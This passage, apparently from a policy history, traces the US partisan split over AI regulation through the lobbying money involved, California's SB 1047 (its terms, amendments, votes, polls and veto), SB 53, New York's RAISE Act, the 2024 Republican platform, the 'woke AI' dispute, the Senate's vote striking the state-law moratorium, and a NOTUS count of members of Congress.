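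| Open Philanthropy to CSET, 2019–2021 | $97 million | Research on technology and security |
| Open Philanthropy to RAND, 2023 | $16 million | Research and training |
| All donors to Horizon, 2022–2024 | $30.1 million | Fellowships and related work |

Lazzaro gives the first lobbying figure and Hausenloy the second. The Center for AI Policy's figure comes from Legis1, a company that compiles lobbying disclosures. The technology companies' 2024 total is about 127 times the centre's, but it includes lobbying on tax, privacy and competition law. If only 5% of it concerned AI, the companies spent about $3.1 million on AI lobbying, more than six times what the centre spent over a slightly longer period. Other safety groups also lobbied, so the gap between the companies and safety groups as a whole was smaller.

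The safety donors had the advantage in research and staff. The funding for CSET alone exceeded what the big companies spent on federal lobbying in a year. Companies also fund think tanks, trade associations and experts, but they do not have to disclose most of that spending, so nobody can calculate a reliable total for either side.

The records are consistent with organised interests playing a role in the party split, but not with each side simply having bought a party. The parties divided even though safety donors had already been funding staff in both parties' offices. Accusations about the money may have done more to split the parties than the persuasion it funded. Both sides have since turned to elections. By mid-2026, the main industry super PAC had reported raising $125 million and its safety-minded rival $80 million, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

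## California's SB 1047 and who took which side

People can favour both AI safety and innovation in general, but in 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, forced much of the AI industry and the Democratic Party to accept or reject particular rules. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Its final title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act.

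The bill's three sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement; the youth group Encode Justice; and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security California Action. A supporter writing at Astral Codex Ten credits the progressive group with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford their own.

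Most state AI bills at the time dealt with what AI systems produced, such as discriminatory decisions or misleading content. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that SB 1047 instead focused mainly on how companies developed the systems.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The cost test would have kept the bill from reaching smaller companies as computing became cheaper. If a training run above the 10^26 threshold cost $140 million in 2024 and prices then halved, the same run would cost $70 million and the bill would no longer apply. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) would have taken on the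 same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

Wiener's bill covered only "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Other harms of similar severity counted too. The bill did not hold developers responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

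Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety plan that explained how to test it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required yearly outside audits from 2026, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for whistleblowers. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

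SB 1047 was stricter than Biden's order, which let companies release a model that did badly in tests, but weaker than Blumenthal and Hawley's plan, which would have required developers to get a licence. Under SB 1047, developers would have assessed the safety of their own models, and California's attorney general could have sued them if they did so carelessly.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the limits would be $20 million and $60 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, or a court order to stop a violation. If someone misused a model, the developer's liability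 would depend on whether it had taken "reasonable care", which a court would judge partly by comparing its precautions with those of other companies making similarly powerful models.

### The August amendments

Wiener amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In mid-August he made four large concessions, mostly in response to the industry:

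- He dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would instead approve regulations written by an existing state agency.
- He dropped the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state.
- He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already used in negligence cases.
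- He limited the largest penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Earlier drafts would have let the state seek them before anything had gone wrong.

Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in July. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". He added that the company was not certain of this and still found some provisions concerning or ambiguous. Many people treated the letter as an endorsement, although Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill.

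### Supporters and opponents

| | Position | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | For | AI has great promise and serious risks, and a law needs "real teeth" to address them |
| Yoshua Bengio | For | The bill was the bare minimum for effective regulation |
| Elon Musk | For | Governments regulate other products that may endanger the public |
| Anthropic | Leaning for | The amended bill would probably do more good than harm |
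| OpenAI | Against | It would slow innovation and drive engineers away, and Congress should set such rules |
| Meta | Against | It would deter companies from releasing open models |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Governments should punish misuse of AI and not burden start-ups that develop it |
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | It would hurt open-source developers and academic researchers |
| Nancy Pelosi | Against | It was well-intentioned but ill-informed |
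| Eight other House Democrats from California | Against | It focused on extreme scenarios, and nobody had yet developed reliable tests for them |

The bill divided AI researchers. Hinton and Bengio, who supported it, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who worked for Meta and opposed it. Li, a Stanford professor whose image database ImageNet had helped start the deep learning boom, also opposed it. The bill also divided companies from their staff. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some from OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter supporting it.

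Musk's endorsement was awkward for both sides, since he had backed Donald Trump for president the month before and his company xAI would have had to obey the law. Astral Codex Ten especially welcomed his support because the bill's Silicon Valley opponents had tried to present it as the work of "nanny-state Democrats". Musk was also suing OpenAI, so rivalry may have influenced his position, but the law would have applied to both companies.

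The most prominent Democrats who spoke about the bill opposed it. Pelosi, the former House Speaker, represented San Francisco, as did Wiener. The eight other House Democrats included Ro Khanna, whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, and Zoe Lofgren of the House Science Committee. Lofgren complained that the bill focused too much on hypothetical existential risks and too little on misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Her argument resembles that of the "ethics" researchers who had criticised the pause letter. She wanted to regulate different things, a position that does not fit easily into the safety-versus-innovation framing.

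Not all supporters of SB 1047 feared that AI would cause human extinction. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible, because AI might help hackers or foreign states attack infrastructure. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also asked Newsom to sign it.

Some critics of SB 1047 wanted a different bill, while others objected to this kind of regulation altogether. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, told Fortune (2024) that he agreed with making developers more accountable. But he thought the drafters had misunderstood how people build AI, since public and philanthropic organisations may also train large models. In the same article, Daniel Jeffries, who runs a start-up, objected to an unelected board enforcing vague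 standards. He wanted laws about particular uses, such as autonomous weapons and voice-cloning scams.

KQED reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also lobbied that summer against a bill that regulated particular uses of AI. The bill, by Democratic Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have banned AI discrimination in areas such as housing and health care. Bauer-Kahan withdrew it after a committee limited it to employment.

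OpenAI opposed SB 1047, even though the licensing agency Altman had asked for in 2023 would have restricted the company more. The two positions are consistent if he preferred federal rules to state rules. But Congress was not close to passing federal rules in 2024, so opposing California's bill meant having no such rules for some time.

### Would founders have gone to prison?

In spring 2024 some venture capitalists told start-up founders that SB 1047 could send them to prison. Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage start-ups, repeated this in a letter it asked founders to sign in June, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz made a similar claim on a podcast. The strongest version of the claim was that a developer could go to jail for failing to predict how somebody else would misuse a model.

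The claim had some basis in the bill's text that spring. Wiener's early drafts let developers avoid most duties if they made a "positive safety determination". The law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, defines this as a reasonable belief that the model did not have, and would not come close to having, certain hazardous capabilities. Developers had to certify their conclusions to the state under penalty of perjury, which can lead to prison in California.

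Under SB 1047, a founder would have risked criminal prosecution for lying to the state about her model, but not for a stranger's misuse of it. Perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing it to be false. A founder who tested her model and certified, honestly but wrongly, that it could not help anyone build a weapon would therefore not have committed perjury. She could have been prosecuted if she had seen a test in which the model gave working instructions for a weapon and then certified that no such test existed.

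Few start-ups would have had to certify anything, but the $100 million minimum appeared only in June. Earlier drafts also covered models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, so founders who read the February text could reasonably wonder whether a cheaper model might qualify in a few years. The perjury clause and the performance test were both gone by late August. Under the final bill, a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance, and breaking the main rules carried only civil penalties. The claim was therefore misleading when people first made it and had no basis by the time the legislature voted.

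The complaint about open-source models is stronger. Critics feared that developers would have to be able to shut down copies that other people had already downloaded, which is impossible. Wiener responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. But the bill still required developers to consider what others might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. Meta cannot recall a model from thousands of private computers the way it can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its own website, so it would have had more reason to hesitate before an open release. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who supported the bill, thought that safer open models would attract more users. Both effects are possible, but nobody can measure them because the bill never took effect.

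### The votes

The Assembly, California's lower house, passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. The American Prospect reported an initial count of 41 to nine, with support from at least two Republicans. A bill needs at least 41 votes to pass the 80-seat chamber, and members added votes later that day. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists the final votes by name, so they can be matched to parties and compared with the votes on two other AI bills that day.

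| Bill | Democrats for–against | Republicans for–against |
|---|---|---|
| SB 942, on identifying AI-generated content | 58–0 | 15–0 |
| SB 1047, on catastrophic harm | 46–7 | 2–9 |
| AB 2655, on election deepfakes on large platforms | 59–0 | 0–8 |

Among members who voted on SB 1047, 87% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans supported it. Nine Democrats and six Republicans did not vote, which in California has much the same effect as voting no.

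The vote on election deepfakes was more partisan. All seven Democrats who opposed SB 1047 voted for AB 2655, and Devon Mathis, one of the two Republicans who supported SB 1047, voted against it. AB 2655 would have made large platforms remove or label deceptive election material, an issue similar to the parties' older dispute over social media moderation. The comparison fits Jacobson and colleagues' account of partisan triggers, but it is only suggestive because the three bills also differed in cost and in who lobbied against them.

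The Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May by 32 votes to one, with seven senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. It approved the amended bill on 29 August by 30 votes to nine. Democrats held 32 of the 40 seats in May and 31 in August, after one senator joined the Republicans. Both totals are consistent with a party-line vote, with one Democrat not voting in August, but they don't show how each senator voted. Wiener's office, however, called the August vote bipartisan.

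Republicans seem to have moved from not voting on SB 1047 to opposing it. In a Senate committee in May, all five Democrats voted for the bill and neither Republican voted, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047*. LegiScan's *Roll Call* shows that in an Assembly committee in June, eight Democrats voted for it and three Republicans were absent. Those three Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, voted no on the Assembly floor in August, as did Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who had voted yes in June.

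Wiener weakened the bill over those months, so it is hard to attribute the growing opposition to its text. The industry's campaign grew at the same time, which is consistent with organised interests influencing legislators. But floor votes attract more attention than committee votes, and some members may have waited for the final version before taking a position.

### Polls that gave opposite results

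The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians three times that summer. It found about 59% support for SB 1047 in July, 65% in early August and 70% later that month. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour, 46% against and 26% neutral.

The institute's last question described a law that would require companies to run safety tests and hold them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". Few people would defend a company in that position. The question mentioned no costs or arguments against the bill.

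The chamber told poll respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to decide how people could develop AI models, and that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". It added that some people expected companies and jobs to leave California. The question did not mention catastrophic harm or safety tests, so it left out the bill's purpose.

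The chamber's description was also less accurate. Wiener removed the planned agency in August. Under the final text, a company could owe $20 million for a first violation only if it had spent at least $200 million on computing to train the model, which is more than a small start-up in the usual sense has to spend.

Two more polls came from the bill's sponsors. David Binder Research found 77% support among Californians, and YouGov found 78% among registered voters nationwide. Both used nearly the same description of the bill, with examples such as shutting down the power grid and building biological weapons.

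Together, the polls suggest that most people liked the idea of testing powerful AI systems and that many disliked the idea of bureaucrats fining start-ups. They give little indication of how many voters had a settled opinion of SB 1047 itself. They also cannot show exactly how much the wording mattered, because the pollsters asked different people at different times. To measure that, a researcher would have to randomly assign respondents in a single survey to one of the two descriptions.

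### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave three main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

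The first reason has some merit, because SB 1047 had no equivalent of the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models. The second is weaker, because a company that releases a general-purpose model cannot know all the ways people will use it, and someone planning an attack will not disclose that use. Newsom also called for evidence, but the strongest evidence of catastrophic risk might come from a catastrophe, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for one before acting.

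Newsom's veto message partly fit the safety-versus-innovation framing. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public. But he also said the bill protected people too little because it left out small models. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor seemed to think the bill both went too far and did not go far enough.

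Newsom supported some AI rules. He wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, and he accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. We cannot tell from the message how much lobbying or his national ambitions influenced his reasons. In its statement on the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) called AI safety "critical" but said that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as a global hub.

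Legislators did not try to override the veto. An override needed two-thirds of each chamber, which meant 54 votes in the Assembly, and the bill had received 48 there.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend workable rules. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report in June 2025 favoured transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener used it to expand a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 was the first American law aimed mainly at catastrophic risk from frontier models.

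New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law more closely.

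| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Similar to SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
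| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Largest penalty for a violation | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 would have required developers to meet a standard of care set by law, whereas the two later laws mainly require them to publish their own standards, follow them and report serious problems. Under SB 1047, a second violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train could have brought a $300 million penalty, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. Audits returned in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills setting out a framework for independent auditing of AI systems.

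Several opponents became less hostile. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat compliance with federal or European rules as enough, but welcomed the signed law as a step towards a common national approach. Meta called the law a positive step. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke favourably of New York's law but still asked for federal legislation. Andreessen Horowitz continued to object to states regulating how companies develop AI.

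The companies may have welcomed SB 53 without changing their minds about SB 1047. Wiener had removed the parts they disliked most, and the largest developers were already publishing safety plans, so for them SB 53 added some legal risk to things they mostly did anyway. Their reaction suggests that the 2024 dispute was largely about liability and state control over releases, because a company that regarded all safety rules as an attack on innovation would have had no reason to welcome weaker ones.

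### What California can show about the country

California is a poor place to measure national polarisation. Democrats held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers in 2024, so Republicans could not block SB 1047 and had little reason to bargain over it. The arguments that mattered were among Democrats. The same bill might divide people differently in a state where the parties are evenly matched and a sponsor would need Republican votes. Many of the companies concerned are also based in California, which gave its Democrats an unusually strong economic reason to listen to them.

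Democrats as a party did not yet stand for AI safety in 2024, since Pelosi, Khanna and Lofgren opposed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. The industry was also divided over regulation, as Anthropic's letter and Musk's endorsement show. Party still predicted Assembly votes fairly well, even though Musk, one of the bill's best-known advocates, supported Trump. Views about the role of government explain the party gap better than a division into safety and innovation camps does, since the Republicans who opposed SB 1047 did not object to identifying AI-generated content.

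The bill's supporters saw the veto as evidence that a strong rule was hard to pass even in a Democratic state, while companies saw that a single state could come close to regulating every major developer in the country, including those based elsewhere. Wiener's bill acknowledged that federal law could override it, and after 2024 the industry and its allies in Washington sought a federal law that would override state rules. Wiener and Bores both later ran for Congress, which would decide the question of preemption.

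## Party platforms, statements and votes in Washington

The national Republican Party adopted an official position on AI rules six weeks before California's Assembly voted on SB 1047 in August 2024. Donald Trump had stated his own position in December 2023, weeks after Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Trump told a rally in Iowa he would cancel the order on his first day back in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens".

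Trump took a side on AI regulation first, and his party put that position in its platform seven months later. Republicans and Democrats in Congress kept working together on AI proposals for a year after Trump took his position, until the end of 2024. The official record therefore gives no single date for the split.

### The Senate roadmap

A group of two Democratic and two Republican senators that Schumer had formed in 2023 published its "roadmap" for AI policy on 15 May 2024, after nine forums with more than 150 experts. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that more than 70 senators had attended at least one forum. The roadmap recommended $32 billion in emergency funding for AI.

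Schumer again called innovation the "north star", but this time he described two kinds. He used "transformational innovation" for breakthroughs such as a cure for cancer, and "sustainable innovation" for inventing guardrails against harm such as lost jobs and biased systems. Calling both innovation allowed him to avoid the safety-versus-innovation framing, and to avoid saying which should take priority if a safety rule delayed a cancer treatment.

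The four senators asked for money for the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models, and for a strong federal privacy law. They were much vaguer about restrictions on developers (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). They encouraged committees to consider whether new liability standards were necessary. They also asked committees to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then to devise a policy.

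IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, but most of the reaction was hostile (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). Critics complained that it contained few specific proposals, though that vagueness probably helped the four senators agree. A senator who wanted to license AI models and one who wanted only to fund research could both have signed, which is close to what Jacobson and colleagues call a pseudo-consensus. The money for the AI Safety Institute was a firmer commitment, however, since the Biden administration had created the institute to look for dangers.

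Schumer hoped that committees would turn the roadmap into legislation by the end of the year. Congress passed no broad AI law in 2024.

### The Republican platform and the candidates

The Republican platform committee approved the party's platform on 8 July 2024, and the convention adopted it a week later. The platform has two sentences on AI, placed under the heading "Champion Innovation" between promises on cryptocurrency and space travel. In the first, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order, which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In the second, it supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

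The Republican platform makes two separate complaints. The complaint about innovation uses the safety-versus-innovation framing, fourteen months after the friendly Senate hearing with Altman. The complaint about left-wing ideas concerns what AI systems say and who decides it. The platform doesn't mention catastrophic risk, licensing or state AI laws, so a Republican who wanted companies to test models for weapons knowledge could support it without contradiction.

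Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute gave a third reason for the pledge. In the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he called it an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI law by decree. Thierer had opposed many AI rules since before ChatGPT, so he would probably have disliked a statute with the same content. But other conservatives also objected to Biden's use of emergency defence powers to make companies report on their models, and a law passed by both parties would not have raised that objection.

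Fortune (2024) noted that AI was not yet a top concern for voters. The party's leaders had taken a position before most of their supporters had a reason to. According to the theory of party cues, this is when leaders have the most influence.

Trump's views were less clear-cut than his platform. Earlier that year he had called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" in a television interview, because he saw no real solution to it. As president he had signed two AI orders, in 2019 and 2020, that few people found controversial. The 2020 order told federal agencies to have ways to switch off AI systems that behaved inconsistently with their intended use. The remark and the 2020 order don't suggest that he had a settled belief in accelerationism.

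Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent, had spoken about AI's risks in more detail. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, she announced the AI Safety Institute and argued that a deepfake or a biased algorithm could be "existential" for the person it harmed. She used the language of extinction to draw attention to the concerns of the "ethics" researchers. Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024) reported that the Democratic platform mentioned AI's "promise and peril". But when Harris became the first candidate to mention AI in a general-election presidential debate, in September 2024, she talked about winning the race for it.

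Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) found that both candidates wanted American supremacy in AI and would probably let national security and the technology industry shape their policies, so the campaign did not offer voters a choice between safety and progress. The candidates disagreed over whether the federal government should set standards for developers. Republican and Democratic state legislators had already differed on this kind of question in early 2022.

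### "Woke AI"

In February 2024 people began sharing pictures made by Gemini, Google's chatbot. It had drawn Black and Asian soldiers when asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and it had drawn American founders who were not white. Google quickly stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. The company said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense.

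Image generators learn from pictures on the internet and may draw every doctor or lawyer as white unless engineers correct for it. Google tried to do so, but according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, it overcorrected and gave the right what looked like proof that large technology companies were building political correctness into AI. Elon Musk led an effort to redefine "AI safety" so that a safe system was one without limits on offensive speech. That spring, he told an audience that AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth was politically incorrect.

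JD Vance, Trump's running mate, called "insane political bias" one of the biggest risks of AI, naming ChatGPT and Gemini. Scientific American cited research on 24 AI systems, most of which gave centrist or moderately left-leaning answers to political questions. A conservative could fairly call a moderate lean to the left a bias, but Vance exaggerated it.

People who think safety rules slow innovation want fewer rules, but people who think companies use "safety" as an excuse for censorship may want the government to step in. Their complaint applies even where no rules exist, since Google tuned Gemini without any law requiring it to. Trump stepped in in July 2025, when he signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and politically neutral, which created a new rule and new costs for companies selling to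 the government. The order cited an AI model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders.

The argument began before Gemini's pictures appeared. Andreessen had compared AI alignment to social media censorship in June 2023, and Trump had made his promise about censorship two months before the pictures came out. The pictures gave people who would never read a manifesto an example they could understand at a glance.

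People used "AI safety" to refer both to the pictures and to whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, although the two subjects were unrelated. Ted Cruz's 2024 letter to RAND, which complained about censorship, shows how easily suspicion of one could spread to the other. The innovation and censorship arguments also appealed to different Republicans. A conservative who believed that Google was censoring him had little reason to want Google free from regulation, which caused trouble for the White House in 2025.

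### The House task force

Republicans and Democrats in the House of Representatives kept cooperating throughout the election year. In February 2024 the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed twelve members to a task force on AI. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, led it. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), published by Jeffries's office, lists members ranging from Michael Cloud, a Texas conservative, to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

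The House AI task force published a report with 85 recommendations on 17 December 2024, six weeks after Trump's victory. All 24 members had agreed to the recommendations, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, later told NOTUS that the work had been "a really fun experience".

*Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) covers the task force's recommendations by subject. The twelve Republicans agreed that people should stay involved in important decisions made with AI and that agencies should guard against discriminatory results, and the twelve Democrats agreed to ease the compliance burden on small businesses. Neither side pressed for restrictions on models that anyone can download.

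The members described several ways Congress could preempt state AI laws. It could set a single national rule, set a minimum or maximum that states had to respect, or forbid state action for a fixed period. They recommended only that Congress commission a study. Five months later, House Republicans voted to forbid state action for ten years.

Obernolte told reporters at the launch that limiting AI's risks and leading the world in innovation were in "fundamental tension", according to *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI*, by the technology trade group NetChoice. So the Republican chairman accepted a version of the safety-versus-innovation framing and still reached agreement with twelve Democrats. This is evidence against the idea that the framing alone drove the parties apart, but it isn't strong, because party leaders chose the members, who were advising Congress rather than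 voting on a law that would cost anybody money.

The NOTUS reporter already doubted that many of the recommendations would become law under Trump, who had just named David Sacks his AI adviser.

### Repeal and the Paris speech

Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement three days later. Fortune (2025) noted that the new order repeated the platform's phrase "human flourishing" and matched Musk's complaints about "woke AI". Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards, called the new order a placeholder until the administration had worked out a strategy. Agencies had already stopped work on Biden's policies.

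Vance gave the clearest account of the new policy at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He told foreign leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill a new industry. He argued that governments should be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules, because such rules may protect the companies from competitors. He also promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and that the administration would not let it become a tool for censorship.

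Vance combined the innovation argument, Andreessen's warning about regulatory capture and the censorship argument in one speech. He also promised that AI would help workers rather than replace them, a promise aimed at a different part of his party.

Republicans in the administration turned against the word "safety" more than against safety work itself. In June 2025 the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the centre kept testing advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks.

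### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI. Republican leaders were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. They needed no Democratic votes, but everything in the bill had to affect the federal budget.

Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban on state AI laws a condition for receiving federal money because a ban alone was not obviously a budget measure. Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states regulating AI would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, believed the wording endangered all $42 billion of an existing programme for rural internet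 access. If she was right, few states could have afforded to keep their AI laws.

Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's side counted 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress as opponents. According to Axios (2025), Republican senators who objected thought their states had good AI laws and did not want to risk the internet grants.

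Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy. She then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

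Some of the 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium may have supported it. Cruz, who had championed the measure, also voted to strike it, MeriTalk reported. Before the vote he acknowledged that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", a remark quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could defeat the moratorium by voting with all 47 senators on the Democratic side. Once enough Republicans had defected, the others gained nothing by voting for a losing and unpopular measure. The result therefore shows that at least a handful of Republicans objected strongly, but is weak evidence of what the rest thought.

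### Why populist Republicans broke with the White House

Blackburn explained her decision in a statement published in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). She feared that the provision would let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She argued that until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy, it should not stop states from protecting their citizens.

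Each group on her list was tied to an existing dispute. Conservatives had campaigned for years to protect children from social media, and many believed that social media companies censored right-wing opinions. The creators mattered in Tennessee, which has a large music industry. The moratorium threatened a 2024 state law against using AI to imitate a singer's voice without permission.

Other Republicans opposed the moratorium for their own reasons. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, voted for the House bill without noticing the moratorium and later said she would have opposed it as a violation of states' rights. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against the moratorium on his radio programme. Josh Hawley, who in 2023 had wanted to license AI models, kept working with Richard Blumenthal. In September 2025 the two senators proposed that developers submit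 their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

These Republicans drew on the distrust of technology companies that the "woke AI" dispute had strengthened, but they reached the opposite conclusion from the administration. Vance argued that the government should not help large companies entrench themselves through regulation. Blackburn thought that leaving those companies alone also helped them.

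Their position is hard to explain if Republicans simply followed Trump. Cruz maintained that the president supported the five-year compromise, but Blackburn still rejected it. The most likely reasons are Tennessee's music industry and existing state law. This gives some support to organised interests as an explanation, although here the interest favoured regulation.

Republican leaders revived preemption that autumn and looked for a way to add it to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some internet funding from the states on that list. An executive order cannot override a state law, so the administration needed to win in court or persuade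 Congress. Trump asked his advisers to draft a law that would preempt state rules but exempt certain subjects, including child safety, the subject of one of Blackburn's main objections.

Thierer had criticised Biden for trying to make AI law by decree. By the end of 2025 Trump was relying on an executive order too, because Congress had not passed the law he wanted.

### Sorting 256 members of Congress

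In an article published in June 2026, Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, tried to establish how far apart the parties had moved on AI. She searched for public statements on AI and AI bills from as many members of Congress as possible, and found enough to classify 256 of the 535 senators and representatives as positive towards AI, critical of it or mixed.

| | Positive | Critical |
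|---|---|---|
| Republicans (118) | Nearly 70% | Less than 15% |
| Democrats (134) | Less than 15% | Nearly 60% |

(The counts for the two parties and three independents add up to 255, so the article is out by one somewhere.)

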